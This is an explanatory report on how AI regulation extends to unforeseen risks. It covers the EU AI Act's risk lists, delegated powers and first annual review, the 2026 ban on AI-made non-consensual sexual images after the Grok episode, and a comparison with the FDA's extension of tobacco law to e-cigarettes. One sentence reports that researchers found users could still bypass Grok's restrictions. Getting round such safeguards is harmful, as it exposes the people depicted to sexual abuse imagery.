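# How AI Oversight Can Expand to Cover Risks Its Authors Did Not Foresee

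## How a rulebook can reach a risk its authors did not foresee

Laws and company policies on artificial intelligence (AI) usually name the risks they cover. A statute may list the uses of AI that carry extra duties, and a developer's safety policy may list the dangers its staff test for, such as cyberattacks or help with biological weapons. A risk domain is a kind of harm that a rulebook treats as its own category. New kinds of harm keep appearing outside the named domains, and someone then has to decide whether to extend the rules to them, and by what procedure. The European Union's AI Act, the first comprehensive law on the subject, needed such an extension before it was finished.

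The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft sorted AI systems by intended purpose. A system meant for education or law enforcement could count as high-risk and carry heavy duties, while most other software carried few or none. The drafters expected the scheme to last. The European Parliament's summary of the proposal mentions "a single future-proof definition of AI".

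OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The model behind such a chatbot can help with a medical diagnosis, write a poem or produce software. The draft EU AI Act put those uses at different levels of risk, so it could not classify the model itself by purpose. Schrepel (2026) argues in *Adaptive Regulation* that no reading of the draft, however generous, could have fixed this. Lawmakers added a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and have no single stated use. Providers of the most capable ones have extra duties because of systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to those models. The European Commission's text of *Article 51* presumes that a model belongs in this group once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a computer's basic arithmetic steps.

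The drafting history is more complicated than this account suggests. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023), people were calling for rules on general-purpose AI as early as August 2021. Slovenia, which then chaired the Council of member-state governments, added an article that excluded such AI from the Act unless someone put it to a use the Act already covered. France took over the chair and reversed this. Its text of May 2022, six months before ChatGPT's release, placed duties on general-purpose systems "which may be used as high risk AI systems", as quoted in Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022). Schrepel credits the European Parliament with the new chapter, but the Council's *Proposal for a Regulation* (2023), a negotiating note from that November, shows a Council article on general-purpose systems being merged with a Parliament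 article on the models underneath them. Agence Europe reported that negotiators settled the matter in the first 22 hours of talks that December, and Parliament's approach seems to have prevailed.

Some lawmakers had seen the problem coming, and ChatGPT made it urgent. Fixing the law was fairly easy because it had not yet been adopted. Schrepel concludes that adoption before November 2022 would have locked in the old design, which is probably too strong. The Commission proposed amendments to the finished Act on 19 November 2025, and the resulting law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, dates from 8 July 2026, less than eight months later. But those amendments began as a simplification of existing duties. A new chapter on a contested subject would likely take longer, and the original Act took more than three years.

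### Why lists leave gaps, and when broad wording helps

The advantage of a list is that a company can read it and know in advance whether a duty applies. But a list covers only what its drafters knew about, so it has no entry for a harm that had not yet appeared when they wrote it. Other harms fall between two entries or grow out of a use that looked trivial at the time. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), from the GW Regulatory Studies Center, uses the term "reactive" risk for cases where a technology's operators respond to a rule by getting around it. A manufacturer that can avoid being covered by changing a product slightly has a reason to do so.

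The usual way to make a rulebook cover unforeseen risks is to word it more broadly. The EU does this through technology neutrality, which means that rules address the uses and effects of technology and leave the technical means open. Ojanen (2025), in *Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation*, traces the EU's approach to telecommunications law of 2002. The AI Act follows this principle when it defines an AI system by its function, which is to infer from inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. The definition covers logic-based programs as well as machine learning. Such wording works well for new techniques put to familiar uses. If developers replace today's neural networks with another technique and sell it for screening job applicants, the rules on screening job applicants still apply.

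A rulebook works badly when a category it relies on no longer applies. "Intended purpose" is a very broad and neutral concept, but it gave no result for a product without a particular purpose, and the whole scheme of duties depended on that result.

France, Germany and Italy opposed tiered duties for general-purpose models, arguing that the Act should regulate applications of AI rather than the technology itself. The Council's negotiating note called the compromise "technology-neutral" because it addressed general-purpose models. Both sides invoked technology neutrality, so the principle did not settle the dispute. Ojanen studied nine policy documents on the Act and found that stakeholders used neutrality as a pretext for their own interests without defining it further. Ojanen concludes that the departures from neutrality, particularly the general-purpose chapter, widened the Act's scope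 and made it more likely to last.

In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) are more worried about the compute threshold. They wrote the paper for the think tank CERRE, with support from Amazon, Microsoft and others. Developers can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, or tune a modest model for a specialty, so the computing used to train a model may soon be a poor guide to its risk. AI agents, which act on their own across changing tasks, do not fit neatly into either the high-risk or the general-purpose category.

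Both assessments can be true, because a specific rule can widen coverage on the day it takes effect and still become outdated sooner than a general one would. The threshold was also partly the result of bargaining. The negotiating note of November 2023 proposed 10^26 operations, and the figure in the final law is ten times lower. Ojanen stresses that broad wording has its own drawback, because vague provisions leave the real decisions to unelected agencies, courts and industry standard-setters.

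### Five mechanisms

The default way to extend a law is an ordinary amendment. The legislature can change anything this way, but it needs time and a majority. Five other mechanisms are meant to be quicker, or at least to make it harder for the legislature to neglect the law.

A sunset clause ends a law or power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The date triggers the renewal decision whether or not anything has gone wrong. Renewal takes a fresh vote, so lawmakers can rewrite any part of the law at that point, including its basic categories. The law lapses if they do nothing, so useful protection can also disappear through delay. A review clause is much weaker, because it requires a law to be reassessed at set times but not changed. The AI Act has an annual review of this kind, and under the European Commission's text of *Article 112* the Commission must propose amendments only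 "if necessary", which the Commission itself judges. The old text stays in force until somebody with a separate power to change the law acts on the review's findings.

Delegated power is authority that a legislature gives an executive body to add to or change rules within stated limits. The executive body usually acts after finding that certain conditions hold, for instance that a new product is as dangerous as those already on a list. Under an EU delegated act, the Commission may change only non-essential parts of a law, and Parliament or the Council can object. *Article 7* of the AI Act, for example, lets the Commission add uses to the high-risk list only within areas the list already names. The executive body can reverse its own decision by the same procedure, a court can strike down a change that exceeds the delegation, and the legislature can take the power back. Constitutions also limit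 how much power a legislature may delegate.

Regulator discretion is a regulator's freedom to decide what a broad legal standard covers and which cases to bring. Under a ban on unfair business practices, a regulator can treat a new practice as unfair without any change to the statute. A complaint, a news report or the staff's own research may prompt a case. Regulators often extend the law this way one company at a time, so other companies have to infer the rule from the outcome. A defendant can contest the regulator's reading in court, and new leadership at the agency can stop bringing such cases.

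An incident trigger is a rule under which reported events start a review, a new duty or an enforcement step. The manufacturer or operator usually makes the report, and the rule sets what must follow and how much may change. The authority can later close the review or lift the duty. A duty only to report is weaker, because the authority may read the report and do nothing. The AI Act falls between the two. Its incident provisions, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IX*, require a provider that has reported a serious incident to investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. That may fix one system, but it does not change what the law covers.

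Schrepel proposes a stronger version in his Regulatory Review essay, *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act*. Lawmakers would have to revise the law itself once a threshold, such as a number of reported incidents, was exceeded. The weak point of any such trigger is the counting, because a reporting form with boxes only for known kinds of harm will miss new ones. Incidents may also go unreported because, as Meyers and colleagues point out, providers of general-purpose models without systemic risk have no comparable duty to monitor their models or report incidents after release.

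A responsible scaling commitment is a developer's promise to strengthen safeguards when its models reach stated levels of capability, called capability thresholds. Developers usually make this promise in a frontier safety framework, a published document on how they assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models. The company can also rewrite the document to add or delete a risk domain, normally without outside consent. Skladany, in *Adaptive AI Laws*, likens these promises to the automatic triggers he would put into statutes, but finds them insufficient because they do not apply to every laboratory, breaking them carries no penalty, and a private firm decides how much safety is enough. A legislature could meet those objections by writing the same thresholds into law, but it would then have to keep them current, which companies can do quickly.

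### Schrepel's study of eight EU laws

Schrepel, a law professor in Amsterdam, examined how far EU lawmakers have built provisions for change into digital law. *Adaptive Regulation* covers eight acts from 2022 to 2024, among them the AI Act, the Chips Act on semiconductors and the Digital Services Act on online platforms. He read each against 14 criteria that follow the life of a legal change:

- Monitoring (three criteria): whether regulators must collect data on the law's effects, whether they receive it in real time, and whether computers can process it.
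- Triggers (three): whether the law defines indicators for revision, whether it sets a timetable, and whether review is compulsory.
- The change itself (four): the procedure, the areas open to secondary rules, the parts of the law that may change, and whether rules can become laxer as well as stricter.
- Learning (four): whether some body has the task of proposing changes, who may start a revision, whether those affected have a say, and whether an impact assessment must come first.

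Schrepel's *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (2025), a shorter piece on the same data, reports that nearly all the acts set review dates, typically every three to five years, and about 75% require some data collection. The Commission has broad power to issue secondary rules. Six of the eight acts allow any part to be revised, including core definitions, but only through full legislation.

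Of the eight laws, only the Digital Services Act requires anything close to real-time data, and only from the largest platforms. Only the Chips Act and the AI Act define indicators for judging how well they work. The Commission alone can start a formal revision of any of the eight, and national authorities, which may see a problem first, can only advise. The AI Act provides for learning better than the others do, because its AI Board may recommend amendments to the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices.

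Schrepel scored legal texts but did not follow what happened after a new harm appeared, so a good score shows that a law could adapt, but not whether it would or how fast. The shorter piece also wrongly says that the Commission can add high-risk uses under the AI Act but cannot remove them. Article 7 allows removal when a use no longer poses significant risks and removing it would not lower overall protection.

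Schrepel argues from these gaps that laws should be "adaptive" rather than "future-proof". An adaptive law sets out how it will change. He prefers this because he concludes from the drafting of the AI Act that no wording can guarantee a law will stay right without changing, as a future-proof law is supposed to. He would separate stable essentials, such as fundamental rights, from technical parts that officials can revise quickly, and he would give regulators a continuous flow of data. He would expand who can start a review by letting member states with at least 35% of the EU's population petition for one, and a review would begin automatically when an indicator, such as the frequency of harmful incidents, crossed a set level. Expert bodies would keep a public record of each change and the reasons for it. Schrepel expects small firms to benefit too, since the same process could relax duties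 that prove useless.

The most serious objection is that adaptable rules undermine legal certainty, the principle that people must be able to know what the law requires of them. If officials can alter rules whenever circumstances change, they may enforce them arbitrarily, and it becomes hard to plan a product that takes years to build. Schrepel acknowledges the danger but argues that the law can change and still be certain, because public triggers, fixed review dates and a known procedure make the changes predictable.

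A company can prepare for a sunset date or a numerical threshold, but it gets much less warning when a regulator decides that an old standard covers a new practice. Even a company that knows when a rule may change may not know what the new rule will be. Better drafting can reduce this uncertainty but cannot remove it, because the more a mechanism allows regulators to address harms nobody has named, the less a company can tell beforehand whether the rules cover its product.

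### Four measures for comparing the mechanisms

A tobacco regulator's powers and an AI company's safety policy have little in common on paper, so comparing them requires measures that fit both. One such measure is time to coverage, the time between the first well-documented harm of a new kind and the date a binding rule on it takes effect. That first harm may come years after the technology reaches the market. A law with a long transition period has a longer time to coverage than its adoption date suggests. Choosing the starting point takes some judgment, since observers can disagree about which early report was well documented. A voluntary company policy is not strictly a binding rule, so the nearest equivalent to an end date is when the company began to apply the policy.

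Reach is a mechanism's ability to cover a harm that nobody named. A broad standard or a complete rewrite has a lot of reach, while a power to add items within listed areas has little. Even a quick mechanism has little reach if it can only add items similar to those already listed.

Mechanisms that expand a rulebook's coverage differ in whether they can also narrow it. Alarmed lawmakers sometimes impose duties that turn out to be unnecessary, and a mechanism that can only add duties leaves them in place. But if the mechanism can also remove duties, a company under commercial pressure may use it to drop a safeguard that people still need.

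The last measure, check, is who can stop or undo the change. Parliament, the Council and the courts can do so for an EU delegated act, while for a company's safety policy it may be only the company's board.

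## The EU AI Act's risk lists and the ban on AI-made sexual images without consent

Article 5 of the AI Act lists the practices that are illegal throughout the EU, and Annex III, the high-risk list, covers the uses of AI that carry heavier duties. The European Commission can extend the high-risk list by itself, within limits, but adding a prohibition requires Parliament and the Council to pass a law. In May 2026 the Commission published its first review of both lists and added nothing to the high-risk list. Seven weeks later Parliament and the Council prohibited AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent.

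### What the Commission can change by itself

Annex III has eight headings: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, border control, and justice and democratic processes. Each heading lists specific uses. Employment, for example, includes software that scans job applicants' CVs.

The Commission can add a use to the list by adopting a delegated act under *Article 7* if two conditions are met. The system's intended use must fall within one of the eight areas, and its risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must be at least as great as the risk from uses already on the list. The Commission compares the risks using eleven criteria, including how widely people use the system, whether they can realistically opt out, how reversible the harm is, and whether other EU law already deals with it. It also considers past harm and can use "reports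 or documented allegations" as evidence, so it need not wait for a court to establish the facts.

The comparison with uses already on the list excludes some uses that plainly belong to a listed area. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the first annual review, considered AI cameras that detect traffic offences or measure crowd density. These are law enforcement tools, but the Commission found them less dangerous than the policing uses on the list, mainly because traffic offences are usually administrative rather than criminal. It also said that novelty or public concern alone cannot justify adding a use.

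The Commission cannot add a use to the list if it falls outside all eight areas, however dangerous it may be. The Act's review clause, reproduced in RGPD's *Article 112 Evaluation and review*, requires the Commission to evaluate by 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, whether the list needs new or wider areas. Changing the areas takes legislation, as does changing the prohibitions in Article 5. When the Commission reviews the prohibitions, it checks whether a harmful practice falls outside them and other EU law also fails to deal with it. If so, it reports this to Parliament and the Council and considers proposing a law.

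Article 97 sets the terms of the delegation, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, restates them. The Commission holds the power for five years from 1 August 2024 and must report on the delegation at least nine months before the term ends. The term then renews automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council opposes this at least three months before it ends. Either institution can also revoke the delegation at any time, although delegated acts already in force stay in force. Each new act goes to both institutions, and either can block it by objecting within three months, a period that either can extend by three more.

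The Commission may not be able to use its power to extend the high-risk list yet. Article 7, which contains the power, is in a part of the Act that was due to apply from 2 August 2026, and the amending regulation moved that date to 2 December 2027 for systems on the list. On a literal reading, the Commission cannot extend the list until then, three years and four months into the power's five-year term. But Article 97 confers the power from August 2024, so it could also be argued that the Commission can already use it. The amending regulation's recitals, which explain its purpose, justify the delay by the lack of technical standards and national authorities. The Commission does not need these to add an entry to the list, though companies may need them before they can comply.

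### The first annual review

The Commission must assess both lists once a year. It missed the first deadline, in August 2025 (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI Act’s bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April*). The review came out on 20 May 2026, more than nine months late.

The Commission drew on the views of member states, a public consultation and a database of incidents. It consulted the member states in May and June 2025 through subgroups of the AI Board, where national representatives meet. Most of those present saw no need for new prohibitions, and nine states confirmed this in writing. Seven did the same for the high-risk list. One state suggested a ban on AI systems that develop or spread malware, but the Commission thought other EU laws already covered this.

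The consultation ran from 6 June to 18 July 2025 and drew 547 responses, 409 of them from organisations. Companies sent 150 and civil society groups 56. Just over 10% of respondents proposed further prohibitions, and around 20% wanted changes to the high-risk list. According to the European Commission, many of the others considered the lists sufficient. But the Commission counted everyone who left the question blank as satisfied, and the consultation was mainly about how to implement the high-risk rules. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how many respondents had examined the lists and found them complete.

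The Commission took its incident data from a monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental body for economic policy. The monitor uses AI to collect cases, mostly from news coverage, and recorded 3,791 incidents between 1 January 2024 and 31 May 2025. Almost half fell outside the AI Act or came under other EU laws, such as those on data protection and copyright. About 10% involved regulated products, mainly medical devices and self-driving vehicles. Others concerned deepfakes without the labels the Act will require, or dangers that had not yet harmed anyone. The Commission examined the remaining 30% or so, roughly 1,100 incidents, more closely. About two-thirds of these concerned practices that Article 5 prohibits or might need to prohibit, and the rest fell under the headings of the high-risk list.

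The Commission gave few exact proportions because the database entries were often too short for a legal judgment. The sorting is a bigger problem, because an incident entered the high-risk analysis only if it fell under one of the eight existing headings. A harm in a ninth area would have gone into another group, probably the one for incidents outside the Act, where nobody looked at it further. The Commission could reply that new headings were not part of this review, but the 2028 evaluation will have to sort incidents differently if it is to find a missing area.

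Many incidents fell under a heading but did not clearly match any use listed there, and a significant number of these were political disinformation campaigns. The Commission pointed to labelling duties, the Digital Services Act and the EU's rules on political advertising, and said its forthcoming guidelines might treat some of these systems as election tools already on the list. It promised to monitor several other uses that respondents had raised, including tenant screening and debt collection, but did not add any of them to the list.

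On the prohibitions, the Commission noted one potential gap, for AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent.

### Why therapy and companion chatbots stayed off the high-risk list

One member state asked whether self-help chatbots, which offer emotional guidance and mental health support, should count as high-risk. Companion chatbots also came up repeatedly in the consultation. The European Commission accepted that bad guidance could damage users' mental health, but it thought existing law dealt with part of the problem. A chatbot sold as a treatment for a specific condition is likely to be a medical device and subject to strict controls. A chatbot that harmfully manipulates users or exploits their vulnerabilities may be illegal under Article 5. Emotion recognition is already on the high-risk list, and users of any chatbot have a right to know they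 are talking to a machine.

That leaves ordinary wellbeing apps and companions, which make no medical claims and do not set out to manipulate anyone. The Commission conceded that most self-help chatbots do not match any use on the high-risk list. It still chose to monitor how the existing rules work and gather evidence before considering a change. Disclosure seems a weak safeguard here, since people can know that a companion is software and still come to depend on it.

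More evidence may not be enough to get these chatbots onto the list, because none of its eight headings is health or companionship. The Commission might argue that mental health support is an essential service, although the uses under that heading mostly concern decisions that companion chatbots do not make, such as who qualifies for welfare benefits or what an insurer charges. Covering these chatbots properly would probably require legislation to add a new heading. Utah's legislature was not constrained by such a list when it passed a separate statute on mental health chatbots.

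### How the ban on sexual deepfakes came about

People were using AI to make sexual images of others well before the Commission finished its review. AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy group, had reported on cases in Spanish schools. It also cites a report in the magazine *Der Spiegel* that in 2024 people used AI to create naked images of young women and girls at more than 500 South Korean schools and universities. Such images appeared in the Commission's incident data, and several respondents raised them in the 2025 consultation, but the Commission left them out of its 19 November 2025 proposal to simplify the AI Act.

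In late December 2025, users of the social network X began using its built-in chatbot Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn ordinary photographs of women and children into sexual images. Smalley's *European Council includes ban on nudification tools in its proposal* puts the number of intimate images made without consent in the millions. xAI first limited the function to paying subscribers and then blocked it wherever such images are illegal. According to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes*, the research group AI Forensics found that users could still bypass the restrictions. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok entirely.

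In January, the Commission opened an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, which could cover Grok because it was part of a large platform. Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* points out that the law may not cover a separate "nudification" app, whose only function is to undress people in photographs. MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026) reported that 57 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission on 15 January to ban such apps under the AI Act.

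Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, was not convinced that a ban was necessary. In a written answer described in Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes*, she argued that existing legislation, starting with the Digital Services Act, could already secure a degree of compliance. But by 11 March the Commission had told lawmakers that the AI Act's current prohibitions "would not" apply to these systems, according to The Irish Times' *Apps creating child abuse content not banned under existing EU law* (2026).

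Article 5 prohibits AI that manipulates or deceives people, or exploits their vulnerabilities, in ways that cause significant harm. The Commission's review concluded that these prohibitions do not cover nudification apps, because the apps do not manipulate victims into harmful behaviour. A nudification app alters a picture of the victim, who may never encounter the app.

France and Spain had already proposed writing a ban into the simplification package in a Council document of 11 February, according to Agence Europe's *France and Spain want to amend AI Act*. In member states' comments published by the Council of the EU, Ireland supported adding a ban, while Finland opposed it because new prohibitions could delay a package that companies needed before August.

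On 13 March, the Council adopted a position that included a ban. Parliament did the same on 26 March, although its lead negotiators had left a ban out of their first draft, according to Digital Watch's *EU split widens over ban on AI nudification apps*. The two institutions reached a deal on 7 May, and Parliament approved the text on 16 June. The regulation dates from 8 July, and its new prohibitions have applied since 2 December 2026.

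The formal review had little influence on the deal because the Commission published it 13 days later. But its legal analysis had already reached lawmakers through the March letter and ruled out the argument that existing prohibitions were enough.

### How long coverage took

The answer depends on where the count starts.

| Starting point | Date | Time until the ban applied |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the review's incident data | 1 January 2024 | 35 months |
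| Latest possible date for the South Korean cases | 31 December 2024 | 23 months |
| End of the review's incident data | 31 May 2025 | 18 months |
| Grok images | late December 2025 | about 11 months |

Time to coverage should be counted from before the Grok episode, because the harm was already well documented by then. The Commission does not date the deepfake incidents in its data, so the figure could be anywhere from 18 to 35 months. The South Korean cases narrow the range to between 23 and 35 months, and an earlier case elsewhere would lengthen the figure. The 11 months counted from Grok measure how quickly the EU responded after the harm became a scandal.

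The final regulation came less than five months after the French and Spanish proposal, which is fast for EU legislation. Lawmakers could move quickly because a bill to amend the AI Act was already before them. Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, told Euronews (2026) that they saw the package as an opportunity to fill the gap. The bill also had a hard deadline. Agence Europe noted that without a deal, the high-risk duties would have taken effect on 2 August, before the technical standards were ready.

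If the scandal had broken a year later, the Commission would first have had to propose a new law, and negotiators would not have been under pressure to meet the August deadline. The 11 months are therefore a poor guide to how long the next prohibition will take.

### What the ban covers

The new prohibitions apply to AI systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material. They also apply to systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity, unless the person has explicitly consented to the material's creation.

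A provider breaks the law by marketing a system made for this purpose. It also breaks the law by marketing a more general system if such output is a foreseeable and repeatable result and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The second rule matters for a chatbot like Grok, which has many legitimate uses. The regulation's recitals list examples of suitable safeguards, such as cleaning training data, training a model to refuse and filtering its output, but the regulation does not require any of them. Regulators can therefore expect more as techniques improve, though a company cannot be sure in advance that its filters are good enough. The Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices will not help it much yet, because they date from February 2025 and do not cover the new bans, as Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, points out.

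In April, during negotiations, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) welcomed the planned ban in *Addition to the AI Act* but warned that careless drafting could also ban legitimate uses. The final text has many exceptions, including for cartoons, physically impossible bodies, medical uses and safety testing. It also allows editing an existing intimate picture if the edit does not expose more of the body or change the sexual activity shown.

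The AI Act's ban on intimate images does not apply to realistic pictures of a partly undressed adult if they show no intimate parts or sexual activity. AlgorithmWatch counts pictures that put people in underwear or swimsuits among the abuses seen with Grok on X, and many of those would remain legal under the Act.

Private users are mostly outside the ban too. It covers "deployers" who use a system to make the prohibited material, but the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional activity. A pupil who uses AI at home to turn a classmate's photograph into a nude image would not normally break the AI Act, though this may well be a crime under national law. The Act is aimed at suppliers, which makes sense if a few popular tools account for much of the harm.

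The ban's effect on models that anyone can download is less certain. The Next Web reports that AI Forensics audited tools on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and run small AI tools, and found that only 3% moderated their own output. The regulation covers any AI system with foreseeable sexual output and no adequate safeguards, and its recitals mention open-source releases, so The Next Web understates its reach in arguing that a ban on apps leaves the underlying capability online. A tool that visitors can run on the site probably qualifies as a system, but a model file alone may not, and the Act regulates general-purpose models separately.

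Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) describes research for Green members of Parliament, which found that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU on the afternoon of 2 December, the ban's first day. The tenth, which operated under Estonian law, seemed to have gone offline. Together, the ten sites had more than six million visits from the EU in October. A first-day check cannot show whether enforcement will work, but the operators had known the date for months and most had evidently not acted on it. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they are preventing the spread of these tools.

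The new regulation also divides enforcement between the Commission's AI Office and national authorities. The AI Office supervises AI built into very large platforms, as well as systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model. National authorities supervise most other systems, including many standalone apps. Some of these authorities are very new. Ireland, where Google and Meta have their European headquarters, set up its AI office only five months before the ban applied.

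### The same law loosened other duties

The regulation that added the ban also postponed the duties for high-risk AI. These now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses on the Annex III list, 16 months later than planned, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A job applicant rejected by faulty software in mid-2027 will not have the protection that the original Act would have provided by then.

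Lawmakers relaxed other rules permanently. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI, but they must still take measures to support that knowledge. Lawmakers also moved industrial machinery out of the Act's main regime, and its AI requirements will come through the EU's machinery law. They narrowed the definition of "safety component", so fewer AI features in products will count as high-risk.

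The proposal to deregulate came first, and supporters of the ban then used it to add the ban. Arba Kokalari, the other lead negotiator, told Parliament that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act", according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a press release on the final vote. McNamara described the same package as a way to extend deadlines while strengthening protection where possible. Members voted on the whole package, 423 to 57 with 174 abstentions, so those who wanted the ban but opposed the delay could not vote for the ban alone.

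There was a case for the delay because standards bodies had fallen behind. Without an agreed way to show compliance, a company may spend heavily on meeting a requirement and still get it wrong. But the episode also shows a risk in using full legislation to cover a new harm. Once a law is open to amendment, lawmakers can change any part of it, including parts unrelated to the harm.

A delegated act under Article 7 does not carry this risk, but it can change much less. The Commission can use it to remove individual uses from the list, but not to postpone the duties for all eight areas.

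### Whether the review came too early

The Commission defends changing so little mainly by arguing that a fuller review would have been premature. The prohibitions had applied only since February 2025, and regulators could not enforce them until August 2026. The high-risk duties did not yet apply, and the guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were unfinished. Member states made the same argument. The Commission expects a more substantive evaluation of the prohibitions only after they have applied for at least a year.

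Waiting is reasonable when the question is how well an existing rule works. Nobody yet knows whether telling users they are talking to a machine protects them from a harmful companion chatbot. Article 7 also requires the Commission to consider whether other EU law already prevents or reduces a risk, which is hard to judge before that law applies. Adding to the high-risk list can impose large costs on small developers, which is another reason for some patience.

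A regulator can see that a harm is missing from a list without enforcement experience. The Commission found the deepfake gap by comparing incident reports with the wording of Article 5. It could have done so in August 2025, when the review was due, because its data already ran to the end of May that year. Publishing the review on time would have documented the gap more than four months before the Grok images and three months before the Commission proposed its simplification package. The Commission describes the Act as "flexible and future-proof" and says that monitoring applies even before specific rules do.

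The delay to the high-risk duties makes the defence harder to accept over time. Those duties will not apply until December 2027, so the Commission could also call its 2026 and 2027 reviews of the high-risk list premature. The list could then go unchanged until 2028, four years after the Act entered into force, while companies release new products every few months.

The next assessment is due in 2026, and the Commission has promised to give particular attention to the uses it flagged in the first. It does not appear to have published a second assessment by early December.

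## How the US tobacco regulator came to cover e-cigarettes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines, medical devices and much of the food supply. In 2009 Congress put it in charge of tobacco too, and let it extend the new law to tobacco products that the law did not name. This power is much less restricted than the European Commission's power to add high-risk AI uses, which is limited to eight listed areas. The FDA used its power to issue a rule covering e-cigarettes, which heat a liquid, usually containing nicotine, into a vapour that users inhale. The rule took effect in August 2016, more than seven years after the agency first tried to keep e-cigarettes out of the country.

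### Two failed attempts under the drug law

For most of its history, the FDA said it had no authority over tobacco. In 1996 it reversed itself and limited the sale and advertising of tobacco products, especially to minors. According to Tobacco Control Laws' *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson* (2000), the agency argued that these products were "drug delivery devices" and so fell under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Tobacco companies, retailers and advertisers sued.

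In *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation* (2000), the Supreme Court ruled five to four against the FDA. If cigarettes were medical devices, the agency would have had to ban them as unsafe, yet Congress had passed several tobacco laws that assumed they would stay on sale. The majority concluded that Congress had meant to keep tobacco out of the drug law and regulate it separately. The words "drug" and "device" were broad enough to describe a cigarette, but the Court read them alongside Congress's other actions on tobacco.

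The FDA made a similar argument about e-cigarettes. In April 2009 it refused entry to shipments from overseas factories, treating the products as an unapproved combination of drug and device (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Smoking Everywhere, Inc. v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, 2010). Two distributors, Smoking Everywhere and Sottera, challenged the refusals and won. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the decision in December 2010, in *Sottera v. FDA*. *Yes, e-cigarettes are Tobacco Products (Not Drugs/Devices)* (Carvajal, 2010) explains that the judges applied the Brown and Williamson ruling to all tobacco products as companies customarily market them. The FDA could use the drug law only against sellers who made drug-like claims, such as that the product treats addiction.

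### The power to "deem" a product covered

By then the FDA had another statute to use. The Tobacco Control Act, passed in June 2009, applied immediately to cigarettes, cigarette tobacco, roll-your-own tobacco and smokeless tobacco. It also covers "any other tobacco products" that the health secretary "by regulation deems" to be covered, as quoted in the Fifth Circuit's *Big Time Vapes, Incorporated v. Food & Drug Administration* (2020). The secretary delegated this power to the FDA.

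The clause does not require the agency to show that a product is as dangerous as a cigarette. Its main limit is the Act's definition of a tobacco product, which in 2009 meant anything "made or derived from tobacco" and intended for human consumption, including its components, parts and accessories. Most e-cigarettes qualified because their nicotine came from tobacco leaves.

The FDA still had to make a regulation, which meant publishing a draft and considering public comments. It published the draft on 25 April 2014 and received 135,000 comments, according to Morgan Lewis' *FDA Finalizes Tobacco Products Rule* (2016). The final rule followed on 10 May 2016 and took effect on 8 August. It covered every remaining product that met the definition, except accessories such as ashtrays and hookah tongs. Clissold (2016), in *FDA's Final Deeming Regulations Covers all "Tobacco Products"*, notes that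 it even covered products "that do not yet exist", so a new kind of tobacco product invented in 2018 would be covered from its first sale.

Nobody had yet done long-term studies of e-cigarettes, so the FDA could not say whether the products helped or harmed public health overall. It treated this uncertainty as a reason to regulate, because regulation would require manufacturers to hand over information about their products. By contrast, the European Commission chose to gather evidence about companion chatbots before considering a change to its list.

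Once the FDA deemed e-cigarettes covered, the Act's general duties for manufacturers applied to e-cigarette makers, who had to register, list their products' ingredients and obtain authorisation for any product that was not on the US market on 15 February 2007. Congress had picked that date with cigarettes in mind, and few if any e-cigarettes were on sale by then, so nearly the whole industry formally needed authorisation to stay in business. The companies in the Big Time Vapes case estimated that gathering the data for one application cost from about $180,000 to more than $2 million.

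The FDA promised not to enforce this requirement against existing products for up to three years. In 2017 it postponed the application deadlines again, to 2021 for some products and 2022 for others. A federal court in Maryland struck down that policy after health groups sued, and the deadline eventually became 9 September 2020.

### How long coverage took

The National Youth Tobacco Survey, a yearly federal survey of school students, first included questions about e-cigarettes in 2011. The figures below are for high-school students who had used an e-cigarette in the 30 days before the survey.

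| Year | State of the law | Students using e-cigarettes |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Court rejects use of the drug law | not measured |
| 2011 | No federal tobacco rule on e-cigarettes | 1.5% |
| 2014 | FDA proposes its rule | 13.4% |
| 2016 | Rule takes effect | 11.3% |
| 2019 | FDA still not enforcing authorisation for older products | 27.5% |
| 2020 | Deadline for applications | 19.6% |
| 2022 | Congress covers synthetic nicotine | 14.1% |
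| 2024 | Most applications decided | 7.8% |

Time to coverage is 35 months, counting from September 2013, when the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that e-cigarette use among students had doubled in a year. Nicotine use among teenagers was the harm that came to dominate policy. Counting from the import refusals of April 2009 gives 88 months, but that figure is less fair because the FDA had little evidence then that e-cigarettes were hurting anyone.

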